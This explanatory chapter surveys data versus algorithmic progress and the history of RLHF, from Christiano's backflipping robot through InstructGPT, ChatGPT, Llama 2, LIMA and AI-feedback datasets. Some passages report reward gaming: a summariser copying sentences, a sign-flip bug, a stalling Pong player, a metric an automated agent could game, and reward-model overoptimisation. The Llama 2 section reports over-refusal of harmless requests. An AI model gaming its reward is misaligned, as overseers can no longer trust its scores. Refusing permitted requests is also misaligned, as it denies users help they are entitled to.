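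The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, however. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to the computing power behind a typical notable model of 2023 and arrived at the following breakdown:

| Change | Estimated saving in computing power |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements they included | 2.6-fold |
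| Total | about 3,360-fold |

If they are right, most of the gains that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just one, whose benefit grew as developers used more computing power. But the estimate is fragile, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute, objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Ho's team had credited the Transformer with only a 7-fold gain.

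The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data might explain part of the difference. They roughly estimate that it gave at most a 3-fold gain, but they left this estimate out of the total because it was too uncertain.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more in recent years than nearly all changes to algorithms. Patel and Han tested a version of this claim. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power. Moving from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, to the 2025 one was worth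 a 3.7-fold increase.

The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model in practice. Like the DataComp-LM filter, the classifier was chosen based on its results.

The experiment is the closest equivalent in language modelling to the ablations on ImageNet and AlphaFold, because it varies the data and the method separately. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains seem to overlap more than this description suggests, because fully independent savings should multiply to about 44-fold, while the combined saving they measured, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over the six years.

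The choice of tests also favours certain data. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that mixes web pages with scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han explain that patents and code don't help much with multiple-choice questions in plain English. A test of programming would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

Scale is a larger problem. Their biggest runs used about $10^{19}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of what Gundlach and colleagues took as typical for 2023. Poor text harms small models because they have little capacity, while a large model may benefit from almost any text. Patel and Han also think that new recipes were valuable mainly for keeping enormous training runs stable, which experiments on small models can't measure. So the 12-fold and 3.7-fold figures are good evidence that data matters a lot in small models, but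 they don't show how to divide the credit for the largest ones.

Later estimates of the overall rate vary widely. The Epoch AI review found figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses about 10-fold when later stages of training are included. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, and accepts that his earlier method could have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4-fold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

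Researchers don't agree on whether to count better data as algorithmic progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a single coefficient for data and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a third input alongside computing power and algorithms. Anson Ho has come to think that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because most of it may come from better data.

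Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An agent like Karpathy's could filter the text in different ways, train on each version and keep the best. But it would need a score other than bits per byte, which it could lower by picking pages that resembled the validation text, whether or not they helped the model learn anything else. Someone would first have to decide what the model should be good at and build tests for it.

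## InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A language model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily do what people ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. Instead of writing the story, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments about other characters. That is a reasonable prediction, since writing assignments on the web often come in lists.

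Ouyang's group at OpenAI dealt with the problem by having people write and compare answers, and OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT. It had learned to manage this work partly from a failure in 2019, when its hired labellers strongly preferred summaries that its researchers thought were poor.

### Teaching a robot to do backflips

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but there was no obvious formula for rewarding one. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the **reward model**, learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network controlling the robot to get higher scores from the reward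 model. The comparisons and the training of both networks went on at the same time. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

They also tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

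The timing of the comparisons mattered. In tests with simulated labellers, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, so the reward model learned only from clumsy early play. A Pong player trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. New comparisons had to be collected as the system's behaviour changed, which makes this a case of iterated data design.

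### The summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2. Labellers from Scale AI read four continuations of a text and picked the best.

Training on human comparisons worked well for simple matters of style. Labellers preferred a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to continue stories cheerfully over the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases. They also preferred it in 77% of cases over a model trained on the scores of a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. A few thousand human judgements had therefore produced a better metric for cheerfulness than the existing classifier.

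After training on 60,000 labels, the summarisation model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles, but a program that always copied the first three sentences beat the model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with only 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The difference in accuracy doesn't explain why labellers disliked the human summaries so much. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly looking for copying because it let them work faster, since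 recognising a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase against the article.

The collection system made such habits hard to catch. It added new labels during training, so a careless worker's choices might already have influenced the reward model by the time Scale AI noticed. The researchers picked the same summary as each other about 60% of the time but agreed with the hired labellers only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

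The researchers found the problem by examining the summaries. It didn't show up in any score, because the model was producing what the labellers chose. A bug caused a more drastic failure in one of the story-writing experiments by reversing the sign of the reward. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

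### Better labels, and how much they explain

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sending out comparisons in large batches and retraining their models between batches, which left time to check the labels. They also trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and kept measuring how often labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures for choices among four.

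Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the Reddit users' own in 61% of cases. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. It was higher still for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, and remained about 65% after an adjustment for that model's longer summaries.

Closer supervision of the labellers explains only part of the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, removed unsuitable posts, and started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model had cut whole-sentence copying from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

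The trivial program's results are better evidence that the labelling itself had changed. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying programs did poorly on Reddit posts. Larger models can't explain that reversal, because the comparison doesn't involve a trained model. The choice of posts may have contributed, though. For news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the official summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked.

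Summarisation already had a standard metric, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE scores matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation. For summaries from models trained on comparisons, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Researchers could therefore not have used ROUGE to tell which of the best summaries were better or to guide further improvement.

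Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, so Stiennon and colleagues were unable to run an important ablation, in which people would spend as long writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them.

### Who made InstructGPT's data

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It selected them with a test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers kept the group small to stay in close contact with it.

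At first OpenAI had too few instructions to train on, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 any. Labellers therefore wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT model on the labellers' answers and put it online, and customers began sending it the kind of requests the researchers needed to train later versions.

| Training data | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
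|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An order for 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations are less varied than the first row suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from some of the instructions. Later developers of open chat models have tried to use far fewer demonstrations.

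The researchers revised the labelling instructions throughout the project as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. For a time they asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. During training they told labellers to prioritise helpfulness, but for the final evaluation they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, so they judged the model by a somewhat different standard from the one they had trained it on.

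Two InstructGPT labellers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. Often there was no correct choice, whereas in ImageNet more votes could settle whether a photograph showed a Burmese cat.

### The three steps

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to reproduce the labellers' written answers. The loss on answers kept out of training began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop training. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

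**Fitting a reward model.** Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the training algorithm reduced the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

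Suppose someone asks for a polite email turning down an invitation. Answer A is a short, friendly refusal and answer B is a rambling one. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, so it predicts a probability of about 73% that a labeller will choose A. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm moves the two scores closer. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

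**Reinforcement learning with a penalty.** In the last step, the model wrote answers to new prompts and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it to increase

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

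Suppose the first model wrote A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write A every time. With it, the best policy is to write A about 65% of the time. At that point the penalty has cut A's reward from 1.5 to 0.91, while B, which the model now writes less often than before, has gained a bonus that lifts it from 0.5 to 0.91. Since the two are equal, the model gains nothing by moving further in either direction. In general the best policy is

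$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which has the same form as the rule that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy. The reasons differ, though. Diplodocus could trust its game's score but had to cooperate with people. InstructGPT's reward model was only an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons, and it becomes unreliable for answers unlike any that labellers have ranked. If the algorithm pushes too hard, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

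RLHF is therefore also a way of optimising a metric. In the last step, the algorithm raised a score on 31,144 unlabelled prompts, much as AlphaGo's algorithm raised its win rate. Unlike AlphaGo's win rate, which was determined by the rules of Go, InstructGPT's score came from the opinions of about 40 people and the instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote for them.

### What the labels added

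In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In this comparison, a modest amount of human data work improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

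At equal size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. Some of that gap arose because GPT-3 was awkward to use. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the best was chosen by reward model score. InstructGPT won only 71% of the time against GPT-3 with such a prompt. By the reward model's formula, an 85% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.7, and a 71% win rate to a difference of 0.9. A good prompt closed about half the gap without any further training.

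The other half is harder to divide. Labellers rated the model trained only on demonstrations above GPT-3 with a good prompt, and they rated the model also trained on rankings above both. But that last model used both more human work and a different method, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in the summarisation study.

To test the effect of the training data, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0, two collections that other researchers had assembled from public language benchmarks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of cases and to the T0 model in 79%. They rated even the model trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations slightly higher than both. The benchmarks consisted largely of tasks that a program could score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks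 made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The test favoured InstructGPT because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, though from different customers. This advantage resulted from collecting data for the job the researchers wanted done, and a huge quantity of data made for other purposes was a poor substitute.

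The judges don't seem to have been biased towards their own work. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. When the researchers trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%. Both groups, however, were mostly English speakers from the United States and South-East Asia doing paid work for OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of these labellers, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of OpenAI's customers. They don't claim that these were the right people to ask.

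InstructGPT also learned the labellers' habits from their labels. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that their own instructions had caused this, because they had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain facts. They proposed collecting new data to correct such mistakes.

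### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to his interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2024), that OpenAI had instruction-following models before it thought of a chatbot.

Training ChatGPT required conversations rather than single answers. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), human trainers wrote these conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggested replies while writing their own. OpenAI mixed the conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

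For the rankings, trainers talked to the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model produce several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated the ranking, reward model fitting and reinforcement learning several times. It did not publish the number of trainers or conversations, and ChatGPT also started from a GPT-3.5 model, which was newer than the one InstructGPT started from. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the dialogue data.

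OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT contained no benchmark score or target. OpenAI released it as a free research preview so that users could help find its strengths and weaknesses. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." OpenAI may well have run tests that it didn't describe, but in its public account, people find faults by using the system.

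OpenAI traced several of those faults to its human data. ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Demonstrations could also teach it to make things up. A trainer who knows the date of a battle will write it down, which teaches a model that hasn't learned the date to state one anyway. The right demonstration depends on what the model has learned, which the trainer can't see. Reinforcement learning didn't solve this, because the reward came from people's preferences rather than a source of correct answers.

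After ChatGPT launched, users took over some of the work of checking its answers. They could report bad answers in the chat window, and OpenAI ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for the most useful reports.

### Behaviour or knowledge

If a few tens of thousands of prompts made such a difference, the labels might have taught the model new things, or they might have taught it to use what it already knew. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. These are some of the results:

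| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The average score barely moved, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed what the model could do. Scores on individual exams rose or fell considerably, but the exams are short. The chemistry exam has 60 questions, so a gain of nearly 12 percentage points is seven more correct answers.

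InstructGPT also suggests that training on labellers' work made abilities GPT-3 already had more reliable. The labellers wrote and ranked answers almost entirely in English, yet the model also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code. It could hardly have learned French or programming from the few examples it was given. Without the extra training, GPT-3 gave a proper answer to one of the code questions about half the time.

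The extra training made an early version of InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

The exam comparison is strong evidence, but only about multiple-choice tests. Their questions are answered with a single letter, so they don't test the longer answers people use a chatbot for. OpenAI found it hard to compare longer answers fairly, because its method of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions. The result also applies only to RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2023, not to later reasoning models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

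Within those limits, how credit for ChatGPT is divided between metric optimisation and human data depends heavily on the measure used. RLHF added 0.3 points to the exam results GPT-4 had achieved by lowering its loss on a vast amount of text. But when people compared answers, they preferred those of a model trained on human demonstrations and rankings to those of a model a hundred times larger without that training. A company that looked only at exam scores would have seen almost no reason to do the work that made its model popular.

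### The recipe since 2022

RLHF was still standard in 2025, according to *Decoding Alignment*, but developers have changed who or what makes the comparisons and how they use the results.

Many developers no longer train a separate reward model. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford pointed out that the formula for the best policy also works backwards, since it implies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

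In the email example, the model's probability of producing A rose from 20% to 65%, while its probability of producing B fell from 80% to 35%. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a difference in reward of 1.0, the same as the reward model had assigned. Developers can therefore put this expression into the pairwise loss, where the constants cancel, and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation, removes the reinforcement learning step but still needs someone to say which answer is better.

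The judge is often another language model. In 2022 Anthropic had a model compare answers for harmlessness according to a list of written principles, while people continued to judge helpfulness. For harmlessness, the human work is then mostly writing and revising the principles. For mathematics and code, developers have increasingly replaced preferences with verifiable rewards, which makes this part of training more like AlphaGo Zero's. Preferences remain useful for requests such as writing a polite email. Leading companies seldom publish how many human comparisons they collect, so it is hard to say how much labour of the kind used for InstructGPT goes into the models of 2026.

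## How much human labelling open chat models have needed

Outsiders can't work out how much labelling went into ChatGPT, but developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have often described their labelling. The amounts differ enormously. Meta used more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in July 2023. Two months earlier, researchers from Meta and several universities had trained a surprisingly good assistant on 1,000 examples.

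### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta started with public collections of instructions and answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), results improved notably when the company set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand that hired annotators had written with more care. It stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540. Data from different annotation suppliers produced markedly different models. When the researchers compared 180 of the human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often about as good, so they moved more of the effort to having annotators compare answers.

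For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, picked the better one and said how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had published the year before. Annotators followed separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Like Christiano's Pong player, Llama 2-Chat needed fresh comparisons as it improved, so Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of training.

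Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. For the early versions, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. Later, Meta added PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. The researchers chose between candidate models mostly by reward model score, and had people check the major versions. They also read the outputs and noticed that the third version had become worse at rhyming. They corrected this by training later versions on the best answers from all the earlier ones.

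How much Llama 2-Chat improved depends on the judge. Meta's reward models scored the third version above ChatGPT more than half the time, on both helpfulness and safety. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the final version still won in over 60% of cases. Human raters found hardly any advantage. On about 4,000 prompts, none involving coding or reasoning, they preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties.

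These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the comparisons, the reward models and sometimes the algorithm also changed between versions. Meta varied the data alone in one experiment, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raising the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose considerably and helpfulness scores stayed level. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. Meta's reward models supplied the scores, so the experiment shows that more labels moved the model towards what the labellers had rewarded.

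Meta's researchers had mostly expected demonstrations to be more useful than comparisons, but changed their minds. They argue that a model trained on demonstrations also learns from the badly written ones, and can't write better than the best annotator. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write. The argument is plausible, but Meta didn't run an experiment in which people spend the same time on demonstrations as on comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford.

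Meta used the same routine for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons and demonstrations. Annotators could now edit the answer they preferred, which gave the reward model a third, better answer to learn from. The latest models also generated some of the training examples.

### A thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that very little human labelling is necessary. Its **superficial alignment hypothesis** holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

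They chose 1,000, from these sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |

The researchers took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and used software to remove those that were too short, too long or written in the first person. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because Reddit users often vote for jokes. They wrote their own answers in one consistent tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it.

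They then trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate these answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. As training went on, perplexity on held-out answers got worse while the model's own answers got better. InstructGPT's researchers had had the same problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore decided when to stop training by examining the model's answers to 50 prompts.

Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better in 58% of cases against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, but only 43% against GPT-4, whose answers they preferred in the other 57%. The other assistants started from different pretrained models than LIMA, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training.

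The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled, because Zhou and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model had generated. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. The researchers also trained a smaller LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Making the training set up to 16 times larger, with questions of the same kind, didn't help.

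A few examples of the right kind made a large difference. LIMA's training examples initially included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test chats. After the researchers added 30 conversations, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

LIMA was much less reliable than a commercial product. Its training data contained only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model gave safe answers to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained the dosage. Meta's much larger safety dataset was meant to deal with requests like this, which a test of general helpfulness will mostly miss.

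The count of 1,000 examples also understates the human work that went into LIMA. People had written the forum answers, voted on them and moderated the sites for years. Three-quarters of LIMA's data was therefore inherited from earlier work, like AlphaFold's protein structures. Zhou and colleagues write that assembling even this small set took considerable mental effort and would be hard to scale up.

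### An assistant without any post-training

If post-training mostly selects a style, a good prompt might do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2-Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the answer so far to the original Llama 2, which had no post-training, and checked what it would have written next.

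The chat model and the original model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of cases, and the chat model's token was among the original model's top three in 92.2%. The rest were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone or introduce a refusal. In an answer about a dog breed, the original model also ranked the factual words first, including "Chihuahua".

This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than it appears from the percentages. The original model was continuing an answer that the chat model had started, so the chat model had already made many of the important choices. If 6% of tokens differ, a 200-token answer contains about 12 differing tokens, and just one, such as "cannot", may turn a helpful answer into a refusal.

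Lin and colleagues then tested the idea directly with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three example answers, and the model's parameters stay unchanged. They tested it on 1,000 requests, with GPT-4 scoring most of the answers and ChatGPT scoring those to harmful requests. These are the average scores, out of 5:

| Model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Developer's own post-training |
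|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On this test, Llama 2 thus scored about the same with three examples as with Meta's 27,540 demonstrations and million comparisons. Lin and colleagues don't recommend giving up post-training, though, because they think tasks such as mathematics and coding may still need it. The open models they tested were weak at both, with or without URIAL.

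URIAL also relied indirectly on human labelling. Lin and colleagues took its description of the assistant from Llama 2-Chat and wrote its examples in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a friendly summary. They suggest ChatGPT writes this way because its reward model learned from human feedback. Three examples may be enough to reproduce a style people like, but OpenAI had first used many human judgements to find that style.

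### Good style and wrong answers

LIMA and URIAL both did well when people or language models judged how good their answers seemed, but this may be a poor way to measure ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers that users had collected from ChatGPT, including about 50,000 shared conversations. Crowd workers rated around 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

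The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. But the training had not improved factual knowledge. On the Natural Questions test, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that raters who lacked expertise or time to check mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

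"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining. It found that a larger base model helped far more than additional ChatGPT answers. But its results undermine one of the main arguments for the hypothesis, because LIMA's success was also measured by asking crowd workers which answer they preferred.

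Narrower training worked better. The same LLaMA model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found a similar effect in mathematics in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it rated the LIMA copy's better in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's better in 0.24%.

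Unlike LIMA's chat grades, scores on tasks with a correct answer kept rising as the researchers added examples. They fitted the accuracy $P$ after training on $D$ examples with

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the task and the model. If $b$ were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. (The formula can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.) They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall with thousands.

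Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. During the research, all three worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, but the difference between 14.7% and 46.5% is too large to dismiss. However, this difference doesn't show where the ability came from. Llama 3 might already have been able to solve many of these problems, but not reliably, just as GPT-3 could answer questions about code only some of the time. Ruling this out would require comparing the trained model's results with the best anyone can get from the original by prompting.

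LIMA seems to have been right about style but wrong to generalise from it. A few hundred good examples teach a model to sound like an assistant. For mathematics, thousands of examples continue to help, whether they teach the model something new or get it to use what it already knows.

### Models as labellers

Developers can also hire fewer labellers by having a language model judge the answers, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in 2022. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model first answered a provocative request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. Anthropic then trained it on a model's comparisons of answers, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023 a team at Google used the same method to train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, and people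 liked the two models' summaries about equally.

The best-known open dataset of this kind is UltraFeedback, also from 2023. GPT-4 graded four answers to each of its about 64,000 prompts. AI labels are cheap enough to collect in much larger numbers. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a dataset with roughly a million AI-generated preferences.

People still write the principles or grading instructions, choose the prompts, pick the judge model and check whether its judgements make sense. GPT-4's grades also partly reflect the opinions of OpenAI's labellers, because it was trained with RLHF. An open model trained on GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback inherits those opinions without its developers hiring labellers.

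The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the most complete training recipes. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, it trained Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 demonstrations, many of them written by language models. It then used GPT-4o to rate answers from a range of models, which produced over 270,000 preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In its ablations, comparisons on new prompts improved the model, while extra pairs of answers to the same prompts added little. LIMA also found that the variety of training examples matters more than their number.

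For Olmo 3, released a year later, the institute often did without a judge too. It took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming the large model's would usually be better. Training on the contrast between the two answers improved Olmo 3, whereas training it to imitate the large model's answers made it worse.

### Comparing the open datasets

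Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, held the training method fixed and varied the preference data. They trained two models on each of five open datasets using direct preference optimisation, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
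| Tülu 3's | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO, a general mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

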